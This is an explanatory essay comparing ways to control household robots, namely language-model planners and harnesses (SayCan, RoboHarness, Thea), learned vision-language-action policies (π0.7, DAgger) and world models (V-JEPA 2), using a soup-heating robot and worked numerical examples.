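If you ask a language model for help with a spilled drink, it may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot has no vacuum cleaner and could not use one. SayCan, a Google system from 2022, was an early answer to this problem. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave the robot a fixed list of short skills, such as "pick up the sponge", and used the language model only to score the skills on the list. SayCan multiplies two probabilities for each skill and performs the one with the highest product:

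*score = p(right next step | instruction, steps so far) × p(success | present state)*

The language model supplies the first probability, and a value function supplies the second. The value function is a network trained with a reward of 1 when a skill succeeds and 0 when it fails, so its output for the current camera image approximates the skill's chance of success.

Suppose the soup robot has an empty hand, with a full bowl in front of it and the microwave door open. With invented numbers, the choice might look like this:

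| Skill | Right next step | Chance of success now | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the bowl in the microwave | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| Pick up the bowl | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Start the microwave | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

Using the language model and the value function together, the robot chooses to pick up the bowl. With only the language model, it would choose to put the bowl in the microwave, although it isn't holding the bowl, and with only the value function, it would choose the sponge because the sponge is easy to pick up.

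Ahn and colleagues tried 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. SayCan chose a suitable sequence of skills for 84% of them, and the robot completed 74%. Without the value function, the share of suitable sequences fell to 67%. The drop was largest for instructions that began from varying states, such as with a can already in the robot's hand, where the share fell from 64% to 18%. With a weaker language model in place of PaLM and the same skills, the robot completed 61% of the instructions instead of 74%. This supports the claim that better language models improve a robot's performance, at least for requests like these.

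A serious weakness of SayCan is that after each skill it adds the skill's name to the list of steps so far, even if the skill failed. Suppose the bowl slips out of the hand. The language model might now give "put the bowl in the microwave" 0.85, "start the microwave" 0.10 and "pick up the bowl" only 0.01, because that last step is already on the list. Multiplying these by the same chances of success as before gives 0.017, 0.090 and 0.008, so the robot starts an empty microwave. The value function takes the empty hand into account, but the language model receives no input showing that the grasp failed.

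### Feedback and generated programs

Several of the same researchers then added the missing reports in *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia et al., 2022). The system turns feedback into sentences and inserts them into the text that the language model reads before it chooses the next skill. This feedback can include whether the last skill succeeded and which objects are in view. The model can also ask a question, such as which drink the user wants, and receive an answer. In one trial, the robot had to put two blocks in a bowl, but one was too heavy for it to lift. After a person told the model that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one.

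In the kitchen, the researchers also interfered on purpose so that skills failed. These are the success rates under interference:

| Type of task | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| Handling objects and driving | 0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

The gains are large, but people supplied the object lists in this test, so the last column overstates what the robot could do alone. In a tabletop test with automatic detectors for both kinds of report, success rose from 20% to 90%, with ten runs on each of two tasks. Huang and colleagues also found that the language model sometimes ignored the feedback and chose skills for objects that were not there.

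*Code as Policies*, a method that Jacky Liang and colleagues published in the same period, has the language model write a program that calls the robot's functions. For the soup, the program might run the microwave for thirty seconds, measure the temperature and repeat until the soup reaches 65 degrees. Qu and colleagues note that such programs can contain feedback loops and commands for individual points along a movement. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) still classifies the method as open-loop, because the model writes the program once, in advance. The temperature loop handles soup that is still cold, but the program has the same qualification problem as the planner's operators, because the robot can respond to a locked door only if the program includes code for one.

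### How RoboHarness works

Programmers now often use coding agents, in which a reasoning model writes code, runs it, reads the errors and tries again. A harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and feedback. RoboHarness, from Qu and colleagues at Zhejiang University, connects a coding agent to a robot.

The model first marks points on the image from the robot's head camera, for example on the rim of the bowl. The harness tracks each point from frame to frame, reads its depth from a depth image, and converts its pixel position into a position in space. A point *u* pixels to the left of the image centre, at depth *d*, lies *u* × *d* / *f* to the left of the camera's axis, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. If the rim is 150 pixels to the left at a depth of 0.8 metres and the focal length is 600 pixels, the rim is 0.2 metres to the left. The model receives these coordinates,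 so it doesn't have to judge distances from a picture, a method Qu and colleagues consider unreliable.

Next, the model specifies geometric constraints between points the hand can move and points fixed in the scene. To grasp the bowl, it can require the two fingertips to touch either side of the rim, with a third point to set the angle of the hand. To put the bowl in the microwave, it can require a point on the base to meet the centre of the turntable and a line up through the bowl to be vertical. A solver samples positions for the arm that satisfy the constraints, discards any the arm cannot reach, plans a path to one of those left and carries it out.

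Qu and colleagues prove that constraints of this kind can express any position of a held object relative to another object. If a line on the bowl must coincide with a line in the microwave, the bowl can only slide along that line and turn about it. Making a second pair of lines coincide, not parallel to the first, prevents both movements. The proof assumes that the objects are rigid and that the bowl doesn't shift in the hand. It also covers only positions, so soup can still spill if the arm moves too fast, even when the bowl ends up in the right place.

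The harness keeps updating the coordinates, so the model can check whether an action worked. If the hand rises by ten centimetres and the point on the rim does not, the grasp has failed. The model can then make small adjustments directly to the hand, the wheels or the height of the body and try again. The text the model receives includes monitoring instructions, so the model that chose the action also does much of the checking.

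On ten simulated household tasks, an open model with this harness scored higher on average than several trained VLAs. But a person had written a prompt for each task that included the procedure to follow. Qu and colleagues added these prompts because language models often produced good plans that ignored the robot's body, and the robot knocked things over, fell or got stuck. The test is therefore good evidence that a general model can control a robot through a geometric interface, but much weaker evidence that its common sense can replace a planner. The minimal set of controls is also open to question, because Qu and colleagues report that in CaP-X, another 2026 project, models that wrote robot programs did worse as researchers removed human-designed functions, although feedback from execution helped.

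### Thea's evaluator and memory

When a coding agent runs a command, the operating system returns a code for success or failure. A robot that closes its hand on a bowl gets no such signal. Wang and colleagues designed Thea, a harness for several types of robot, to account for this difference. After every manipulation, Thea automatically calls an evaluator, a separate vision-language model. The evaluator receives only the current camera images and a short description of how the world should look if the action worked. It isn't given the directing model's reasoning, which might bias its verdict. It returns "success", "failure" or "still in progress", along with its evidence. For a failure, it also gives a reason, for example that the robot stopped too far from the bottle. The directing model can then move the robot closer instead of repeating the same grasp.

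Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 90 moments from real robot runs, divided equally among finished, failed and unfinished actions. It was correct about 93% of the time. Its only errors were to judge 2 of the 30 failed actions and 4 of the 30 unfinished ones successful. This is the more serious kind of error, because the robot moves on when it should retry or keep going.

To estimate what the evaluator is worth, they suppose that each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*, that the evaluator is right with probability *α*, and that the robot may try *k* times. The robot tries again whenever the evaluator reports failure, rightly or wrongly, which has probability *q* = *p*(1 − *α*) + (1 − *p*)*α*. The chance that the step ends in a confirmed, real success is then

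*pα*(1 − *qᵏ*) / (1 − *q*).

With *p* = 0.8, *α* = 0.93 and *k* = 5, each step succeeds about 98% of the time, so a five-step task succeeds 91% of the time, compared with 33% without checks. By the same formula, a fifty-step task would succeed only about 38% of the time. More attempts would hardly help, because the evaluator's mistakes limit the success rate. Wang and colleagues regard their formula as conservative, since a robot that knows why it failed can improve its next attempt. It could also overestimate success, because a steamed-up camera can mislead the evaluator as well as the grasping policy.

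Thea's memory also depends on the evaluator. The harness maintains a scene graph of objects and their positions, and updates it after an action only if the evaluator confirms that the action succeeded. Shakey lacked this safeguard. If the evaluator wrongly confirms an action, the graph will be wrong too, though a later observation may correct it. During a task, the harness also keeps notes on what the robot has done and what remains. When the task ends, it saves general facts, such as a user's preferences, in one file and lessons about each tool in others. For example, one lesson is that if no gap appears after the robot pulls a drawer, it should move forward before trying again. The harness adds a summary of these lessons to the tool's description, so the model's input includes them the next time it might use that tool.

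### Errors of a robot run by a prompt

Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence relied much more on written instructions. In *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026), a prompt describes the robot's body, the objects, the permitted actions, safety rules and past mistakes. The model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, receives the prompt and a summary of the current state, chooses one action, gets the result and then chooses the next. The team moved the system from an indoor robot with an arm to a simulated farm robot in about a day, mostly by rewriting the prompt.

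In one test, the indoor robot had to carry a box containing a multimeter from table 3 to table 2. It could not inspect table 2 while holding the box, because turning the arm to look would have tipped the multimeter out. So the robot went to table 2 first, checked that there was space, and then fetched the box. A robot that has to carry a full bowl of soup must plan ahead in the same way.

In other tests the model broke rules in its prompt. It sometimes put objects down without checking for free space. When a user asked for a tool to drive screws, it chose a screwdriver that the prompt described as hard to grasp, and planned a movement that would have hit the table. The user pressed the emergency stop. The model also checked for outside events irregularly, sometimes several times in a row. It occasionally explained how to do a task instead of doing it, so the team added a second model to detect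 this. Lima and colleagues repeated the important safety rules in several parts of the prompt and still saw occasional violations on long tasks. They ran these tests as demonstrations and give no error rates. Newer models may follow instructions better, but putting a rule in a prompt does not guarantee that a model will follow it. Thea puts its strictest rules in ordinary code that the model cannot skip.

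### Whether language models can plan

Subbarao Kambhampati and his group at Arizona State University have long argued that language models cannot reliably make plans or check them without help. In their view, a model mostly reproduces plans that resemble its training text, and it does badly when a problem requires searching through many combinations of steps. They recommend having the model propose plans and a separate program with exact rules accept or reject them.

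One of their tests is a puzzle about stacking blocks. In a disguised version, they replace words such as "stack" with unrelated ones, which doesn't change the logic or affect a conventional planner. In 2024 they found that o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved nearly all of the ordinary puzzles and about half of the disguised ones, but under a quarter of ordinary puzzles that needed at least twenty steps. A year later, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, an established planning program. GPT-5 still did worse when the problems were disguised, but its performance fell less than that of earlier models. The flat claim that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date, but these results don't guarantee that any particular plan is correct.

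People who hold this view can also reply that household plans rarely need much search. Lima and colleagues accept that reasoning models still have trouble with larger planning problems but find them adequate for small, structured robot tasks. Their results fit this assessment, since the robot's worst errors came from ignoring a rule or relying on old information, while its planning errors mostly led to extra trips. If a task needs a long search, the model can pass the search to a planning program, much as TiPToP does.

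Kambhampati's point about checking is harder to answer. A program with exact rules can confirm that a plan empties the hand before the next grasp, but confirming that the hand is actually empty requires sensors and something to interpret their readings. Thea uses another fallible model to interpret them.

### Reasoning time and falling bowls

A reasoning model often needs several seconds to choose an action. A bowl dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, and a robot moving at half a metre per second travels a metre in two seconds. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Thea does not yet act in real time. RoboHarness's simulated tests partly avoided the problem because their time limits counted simulator steps instead of seconds of reasoning.

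The model may also start reasoning long after the event. Lima and colleagues' system checks for events only between actions. When the farm robot's battery ran low during a drive, the robot could keep moving away from its charger until the drive ended. If a drive lasts 40 seconds and an event is equally likely at any moment, the event reaches the model after an average wait of 20 seconds. A faster model would not shorten this wait. Lima and colleagues conclude that the robot needs a monitor that runs during each action and skills that the monitor can interrupt, which most software for language-model agents does not provide.

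Supporters answer that the reasoning model should leave fast reactions to lower-level controllers. Thea already does this for driving. Before the wheels move, ordinary code measures the distance to nearby obstacles again, then blocks or shortens the movement if there is too little room. Other designs pair a slow reasoning model with a fast network that controls the arms. With many surprises, such as a missing bowl or a locked microwave, a few seconds' delay also does no harm.

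The division works as long as the right reaction doesn't depend on the wider situation. A controller is usually right to tighten its grip as soon as a bowl starts to slip. But if the bowl is slipping because a child is pulling on it, a tighter grip could spill hot soup on the child, and the reasoning model won't have time to intervene. Someone has to decide beforehand how the controller should tell these cases apart and what it should do in each. Wang and colleagues list safety around people and limits on force among the problems they have not solved.

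A robot that leaves movement to a controller can also do no better than that controller allows. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers to SayCan, the system chose the right steps for all 21 instructions, but the robot completed only a third of them, because its movements failed.

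## The view that skill should be learned from large amounts of robot experience

Better reasoning would not have helped when SayCan chose the right steps but the arm couldn't open the drawer. Researchers who hold this view conclude that a robot should learn how to move, and how to respond when something goes wrong, from a great deal of demonstration and practice. Sergey Levine and Karol Hausman, two founders of the American company Physical Intelligence, are among its best-known supporters.

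Proponents argue that varied data contains the surprises nobody can list in advance. Someone who writes operators for a planner has to anticipate a locked door or a shallow bowl. Thousands of hours of robot recordings include slipped grasps, cluttered shelves and odd-shaped bowls, along with how people responded. A network can learn a response from these recordings even if nobody has named the problem.

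### Brooks's reactive robots

The idea that a robot can manage without a stored plan predates large robot datasets. From 1986, Rodney Brooks built robots at MIT that reacted directly to what they sensed. The earlier robot Shakey had built a model, planned with it and then acted, by which time the model could be out of date. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model. The history blog A History of AI quotes him as saying that the world is always up to date and contains every detail. On this view, a robot that needs to know whether the bowl is on the table should look at the table instead of relying on a stored model.

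Brooks divided control into layers that all run at once, each with its own connection to the sensors. In an early design, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the second made it wander, and the third steered it towards distant places. A higher layer could override the output of a lower one. If a person stepped in front of the robot, the lowest layer reacted without waiting for the others. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, reported that such robots worked unsupervised in ordinary offices.

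One of them, Herbert, collected drinks cans. Its hand closed whenever something broke a light beam between the fingers, and its arm pulled back whenever the hand closed on an object. So a person could put a can in Herbert's hand while it was still reaching for another, and the robot would carry on as if it had found that can itself. PLANEX could also skip steps when someone helped, but only by checking a list of facts.

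Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, went further and argued that the design of ordinary computers had shaped researchers' ideas about thought, and that animal intelligence works quite differently. Critics doubted that reaction was enough. *Brooks*, a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, objects that memory, reasoning and learning from advice all need concepts, and therefore representations. The soup robot has this problem as soon as it shuts the microwave, because the closed door looks the same whether the soup behind it is hot, cold or missing. Looking again doesn't settle what to do next. Brooks's engineers also had to design every reaction by hand, and today's supporters want to replace that work with learning.

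### How a VLA produces a movement

Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April 2026, is a good example of a current VLA. It takes in up to four camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a text prompt, such as "put the bowl in the microwave" (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). A vision-language model with about 4 billion parameters (the numbers set by training) processes these inputs. A smaller network, the action expert, then produces a chunk of 50 movement commands. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second.

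The action expert uses a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a recorded movement *a*, a set of random numbers *z* of the same size and a mixing level *η* between 0 and 1, and computes

*x = ηa + (1 − η)z.*

The network receives *x*, *η*, the images and the instruction, and learns to estimate *a − z*, the direction from the noise to the movement. To control the robot, it starts from fresh noise and takes five steps, each a fifth of its latest estimate. The resulting movement resembles those in the recordings.

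Flow matching keeps the network from averaging different demonstrations. Suppose half the demonstrators took the bowl by the left side of the rim and half by the right. A network trained to give a single best guess might aim halfway between the two and reach into the middle of the bowl. With flow matching, the network can produce either grasp, depending on the noise it starts from.

The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the 50 commands in a chunk before a new chunk, based on more recent images, replaces the rest. This lets a VLA try again after a failed attempt, as one did with the red cubes in the comparison with TiPToP.

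The robot cannot adjust its plan between camera pictures. At 50 commands a second, 25 commands take half a second, and computing the next chunk takes up to 0.127 seconds more, during which the arm follows the old one. If the bowl slips just after the camera takes a picture, the robot may keep lifting an empty hand for over 0.6 seconds, which is longer than the bowl would take to fall one metre. The motors still correct small errors in the arm's position, but they only bring it back to the old path. On the heavier industrial arms that Ai and colleagues also used, which take 20 commands a second, the same 25 commands last 1.25 seconds.

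### Why copying an expert is fragile

The simplest way to train a policy is to record experts doing the task and train a network to copy what they did in each situation. But experts seldom get into bad situations. If the robot grasps a bowl two centimetres too far to the left, the bowl tilts, and the recordings may contain no tilted bowls. The robot's next action is then more likely to be wrong, which takes it further from the situations in the recordings.

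Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let *ε* be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations the expert would reach. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

*cost of the policy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε.*

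The limit grows with the square of *T* because the policy has *T* chances to make its first mistake, and after that mistake every remaining step, up to *T* of them, may go wrong. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 500, the limit on the extra cost is 250, which is half the number of steps in the task.

This is an upper limit, and most tasks will stay well below it. But Ross and colleagues cite an example in which errors do grow this way. A program predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but afterwards it must use its own previous prediction, so one mistake makes the following predictions wrong until another mistake cancels it. With the same values of *ε* and *T*, their formula for this example gives about 92 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if mistakes did not spread.

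Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The learner attempts the task and inevitably gets into situations the expert would have avoided. The expert then supplies the right action for each of those situations, and the program adds them to the training data, trains a new policy and repeats the process. For a policy with error rate *ε* in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most

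*uTε,*

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If *u* is 1, the limit in the example falls from 250 to 0.5. DAgger's own guarantee has the same form, plus a constant.

The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because *ε* now covers the robot's own messy situations, where choosing correctly is harder. The size of *u* matters even more. An expert can straighten a tilted bowl in a few steps, so *u* is small. If the soup is on the floor, one wrong action may have ruined every remaining step, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the limit is *T²ε* again. Corrections therefore help most with mistakes the robot can undo.

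### Practice and correction in π∗0.6

A person can't easily look at an image of a tilted bowl and state the correct angles for a dozen joints. Physical Intelligence instead has an operator watch the robot and take control when it gets into trouble, so the recording shows how to recover. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, found that this helps with large mistakes but isn't sufficient, though the theory suggests it should be. Taking over interrupts the robot, the quality of the corrections varies, and an operator can do little about subtle faults such as slowness.

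They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by learning which of its actions led to good results. The method, called Recap, starts with the robot attempting the task many times. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for attempts that fail. The program can then calculate the advantage of a stretch of movement:

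*advantage = steps left before − steps left after − steps taken.*

With invented numbers, three stretches of 50 steps might look like this:

| What happens | Steps left before | Steps left after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand lifts the bowl | 400 | 300 | +50 |
| The bowl slips and lands upright | 400 | 420 | −70 |
| The hand picks up the fallen bowl | 420 | 300 | +70 |

The program marks an action as positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and as negative otherwise. It marks every human correction as positive. It then trains the policy on all the recordings, with the mark as part of the input. When the robot works, the input always has the positive mark. The network can thus learn from a clumsy attempt both to avoid the slip and to make the second grasp.

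By the company's own measurements, practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except folding varied laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours. People still had to label the results, step in, and reset the scene between attempts.

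One experiment gives an idea of how much practice a robot needs to remove a single fault. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no human corrections, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. But the experiment used one orange shirt, laid flat in the same way each time, and the researchers already knew which mistake they wanted to remove. The result is good evidence that practice fixes a known, repeatable failure, but it provides little evidence about how a robot would handle a new failure in someone's kitchen.

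The value function also partly addresses the planners' complaint that nobody can find the faulty assumption in a learned policy. Its estimate falls when a grasp slips, so an engineer can see when a task went wrong. The estimate doesn't show why it went wrong, for example whether the bowl was never there or someone had just taken it.

### Memory for longer tasks

*MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, Physical Intelligence, March 2026) points out that many leading VLAs act only on what the cameras currently show. Like Herbert, such a robot has no record of whether it has already put the soup in the microwave. It also has no record of a failed grasp, so it can repeat the same one indefinitely.

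MEM adds two kinds of memory. For recent events, the policy receives a short video, normally six frames taken one second apart, though some experiments use as many as 18 frames covering 54 seconds. The robot can use the video to remember a bowl hidden behind its arm, or to change its grip after a slip. The system has to process the video within a fraction of a second. To save time, some layers of the network compare the patches within each frame, and then compare each patch with the same patch in earlier frames. For 18 frames of 1,000 patches, this takes about 18 million comparisons per layer. Comparing every patch with every other patch across all the frames would take 324 million, which would be too slow.

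For longer tasks, the robot keeps notes in words. A high-level policy reads its previous note and the current images, rewrites the note and chooses the next sub-task, such as "open the microwave". A low-level policy then carries out the sub-task. To create training examples, the researchers gave a language model the list of completed and failed sub-tasks and asked it to keep only what would still matter. For example, "I put three bowls in the cupboard" replaces a description of each bowl. According to the company, the robot can use this system for tasks that need up to fifteen minutes of memory, such as cleaning a kitchen or making a grilled cheese sandwich.

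The notes solve the problem of the closed microwave door, but they bring back the problem Brooks wanted to avoid, which is that a robot's stored description of the world can be wrong. If the button did not go in properly but the note records that the microwave is running, the robot's description is wrong, as Shakey's was. The high-level policy compares its notes with new images, but this helps only if the error is visible.

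### Richer context in π0.7

π0.7 was the company's attempt to use recordings that others would throw away. If a network learns from skilled and clumsy attempts together, it tends to produce something in between. Ai and colleagues therefore attached a description to each recording, with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. They could then train on failures and on other robots' attempts, and ask for quality 5 and no mistakes when the robot was working. They also gave the network more detailed instructions and, in some cases, a picture of how the scene should look at the end of the sub-task.

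Two of their experiments directly test the claim about varied data. In the first, they trained eight versions of the model on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the laundry recordings, with and without the descriptions. Adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse when the descriptions were left out, but it kept improving when they were included. In the second, they removed the 20% of the data with the most varied tasks, and performance on new tasks fell far more than when they removed a random 20%. Variety therefore helped more than quantity, at least for short tasks such as wiping headphones or spinning a desk fan.

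The company reports success rates often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. The lower range is impressive for a single attempt but would make a long job unreliable. If a household job consists of four unfamiliar tasks and their failures are independent, the robot would finish it between 13% and 41% of the time.

In one test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all the folding data came from smaller robots. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators controlling the same arms remotely. The operators had also practised on the smaller robots, but they had never folded a shirt with these arms and had no warm-up, so π0.7 roughly matched skilled people's first attempts. People had tilted the smaller robot's gripper to pick up the cloth, but π0.7 found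 a different method that suited the longer arm, bringing the larger gripper straight down.

Another test resembles the soup task in reverse. The training data showed robots moving food from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. Earlier models struggled to put the food back in the fridge because they tended to repeat the movement in the data regardless of the instruction. π0.7 did much better, but only when another network supplied pictures of the intended result. The system generates a new picture when the sub-task changes or after four seconds, and each picture takes about 1.25 seconds to generate. If someone moves the bowl in the meantime, the policy has to act on live images that show the bowl's new position and a goal picture based on the old one.

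All these results come from the company that makes the model. The VLA that did worse than TiPToP was based on the company's earlier π0.5 and ran on a different robot, so that result can't be applied to π0.7.

### The air fryer

Physical Intelligence also asked π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Told only to load the sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot did part of the job after a few false starts but did not finish, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026). It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer" and "pick up the sweet potato". The company then used the coaching sessions to train a high-level policy that gives these instructions itself. Ai and colleagues report that with this policy, the robot did about as well alone as it had with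 a coach.

The company searched its training data for the source of this ability. It found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in a home, and some more in DROID, a public collection of recordings from another type of robot arm. The company describes these as quite different from what its robot did, and concludes that the model had combined skills in a new way.

The technology site The Decoder disputes this in *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. It found that the DROID clip in the company's own video shows the arm opening the drawer of an air fryer and putting a bottle inside, which is nearly the same task as putting in a sweet potato. Ai and colleagues accept that nobody can say for certain what is new to a model trained on so much data. They reply that generalisation consists of recombining familiar pieces, and that the user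 benefits either way.

That reply is a reasonable defense of the robot's usefulness, but it is less convincing about how the robot will deal with a surprise. If π0.7 needs a fairly close example, its performance will depend on whether one happens to be in the data, and even the company had to search hard to find out. The person coaching the robot also decided what to do and in what order, which is the part of the task a planner or reasoning model would do. So the air fryer task is better evidence that π0.7 can carry out unfamiliar steps than that it can work out which steps are needed.

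### Is there enough data?

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks supporters of this view underestimate how much data they need. In 2025 he estimated that a person would take about 100,000 years to read the text used to train a large language model. He calls the difference between that amount of data and the amount available for robots the "data gap". Amin and colleagues trained π∗0.6 on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, or between one and eleven years of continuous recording. That is roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times less than Goldberg's figure. The ratio is only a rough guide, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot video are not equivalent, but the gap is large under any plausible conversion between them. The text was also available almost free on the internet, while people had to steer robots through most of the demonstrations.

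Supporters reply that demonstrations are only one source of training data. π0.7 also learned from failed attempts, robots working on their own, other laboratories' recordings, and video of people doing household tasks. The video contains no motor commands, but it shows what a room looks like after someone has put a bowl away. The network that produces the goal pictures can learn this from the video, and the policy then generates the arm movements to reach the pictured result. Coaching is another source, since a person can teach a task by describing it, without any equipment.

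They also expect robots doing paid work to collect much of the data themselves. This data would be especially valuable because, as with DAgger, it would come from situations the robots actually get into. But some surprises are rare. If someone leaves a metal spoon in the bowl once in 10,000 times, 50,000 recordings of heating soup would contain about five examples, spread over different kitchens and spoons. Other cases, such as a child pulling at a bowl of hot soup, are ones nobody should record on purpose.

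Goldberg also wants to collect data from working robots, so the two sides are closer than the argument suggests. They disagree about how to make robots good enough to put to work. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering, including explicit models of geometry and physics, to make robots useful now, then letting learning take over more of the job as data accumulates. Physical Intelligence is betting that a general learned policy can do useful work from the start.

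## The view that a robot should learn to predict the results of its actions

π0.7's success with the air fryer may have depended on a few similar recordings in its training data. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI research laboratory, and others who hold this view want a robot to rely less on having seen the right example. They think it should learn a world model, a network that predicts how the state will change after a given action, and use it to compare actions before it moves. If the robot can foresee what each action would do, it can handle a situation for which it has no practised response.

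A learned policy can fail when there is a cloth on the counter if no demonstration included anything similar. A world model only predicts the effects of actions, so the robot has to know what happens when a sliding bowl runs into a cloth, but it doesn't need a recording of someone lifting a bowl to avoid one. Failed attempts are useful too, because a dropped bowl shows what happens when the fingers are too far apart.

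LeCun set out this idea in 2022. According to *VJEPA* (2026), he proposed that an agent should learn to predict at several time scales and plan with those predictions, without needing explicit rewards or having to reconstruct what it will see.

### Planning with a world model

A world model computes *s′ = f(s, a)*, where *s* is the present state, *a* is an action and *s′* is the predicted next state. By feeding each predicted state back into the model, the robot can predict the result of a whole sequence of actions. The number of actions it looks ahead is the horizon, *H*. The robot gives each step a cost *c* and looks for the sequence with the lowest total:

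*J = c(a₁, s₂) + c(a₂, s₃) + … + c(a_H, s_{H+1}).*

It then carries out only the first action, observes the new state and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Suppose the soup robot has to move a full bowl along the counter to the microwave. It can slide the bowl in two pushes, or lift it and then carry it across. The cost is one point per second and one point per millilitre of spilled soup. With invented numbers, the model might predict these results:

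| Plan | First action | Second action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slide, clear counter | 2 s, no spill | 2 s, no spill | 4 |
| Slide, folded cloth halfway along | 2 s, no spill | 2 s, 30 ml spilled | 34 |
| Lift and carry, with or without the cloth | 4 s, 2 ml spilled | 4 s, 2 ml spilled | 12 |

The robot slides the bowl if the counter is clear and lifts it if the cloth is there, although nobody gave it a rule about cloths. To do this, it has to look two actions ahead. If it looked only one action ahead, it would compare a penalty of 2 for the first push with 6 for the lift, and push the bowl towards the cloth. After lifting the bowl, it looks again, and if the bowl has slipped back onto the counter, it plans from there.

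A real arm can move in infinitely many ways, so the robot can't list every plan. A common solution is the cross-entropy method. The program tries several hundred random action sequences in the model, keeps the best ones, generates a new batch similar to those, and repeats this several times.

### How prediction errors grow

Each prediction after the first starts from a state that is already slightly wrong. Let *ε* be the largest error the model makes in one step from a correct state, and let *L* be the most that one step can multiply an existing error. The error after each step is then at most *L* times the previous error, plus *ε*. After *H* steps, this adds up to at most

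*ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = ε(Lᴴ − 1)/(L − 1).*

If *L* is exactly 1, the limit is simply *Hε*.

| Growth factor *L* | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5*ε* | 9.6*ε* |
| 1 | 10*ε* | 30*ε* |
| 1.1 | 16*ε* | 164*ε* |

If the model can misplace the bowl by a millimetre in one step and *L* is 1.1, the prediction may be off by 1.6 centimetres after ten steps and by 16 centimetres, about the width of the bowl, after thirty. The growth factor depends on the physics. Fingers closing on the bowl tend to centre it, which shrinks an error in its position. If the bowl is balanced on the edge of the counter, a tiny error can change whether the model predicts a fall.

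Frequent observation helps because it replaces the predicted state with a measured one. If the robot observes its surroundings every ten steps, the model's errors can grow only to 16*ε* between observations, although any measurement error also grows, by a factor of up to 2.6. But the camera can't correct predictions about things it doesn't detect, such as the temperature of the soup. The robot also needs a long prediction when an early choice is hard to reverse, such as whether to carry the bowl across a wet floor.

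The formula optimistically assumes that *ε* stays constant. The one-step error probably grows as predicted states drift away from the training data. Ross and colleagues described the same problem in policies that copy an expert. The remedy, also similar, is to train the model on sequences in which it has to continue from its own predictions.

### V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA

Meta's V-JEPA 2 was an early test of LeCun's proposal on real robots. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a network that predicts a learned summary of an image instead of its pixels. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on over a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip and had the network predict a summary of the hidden parts. The summary can leave out details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

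They then trained a second network on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network predicts the next summary from the current summary and a movement of the arm. The recordings had no labels showing what the robot was trying to do or whether it succeeded. To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result, and the planner searches for movements that bring the predicted summary as close as possible to the photograph's.

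The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a VLA that they had adapted to the same type of arm. The figures are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
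| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are good results for so little robot data, but people did part of the planning. For the pick-and-place tasks, they supplied photographs of two intermediate stages and the final result, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Each action took 16 seconds to plan, so this version was too slow to catch a slipping bowl.

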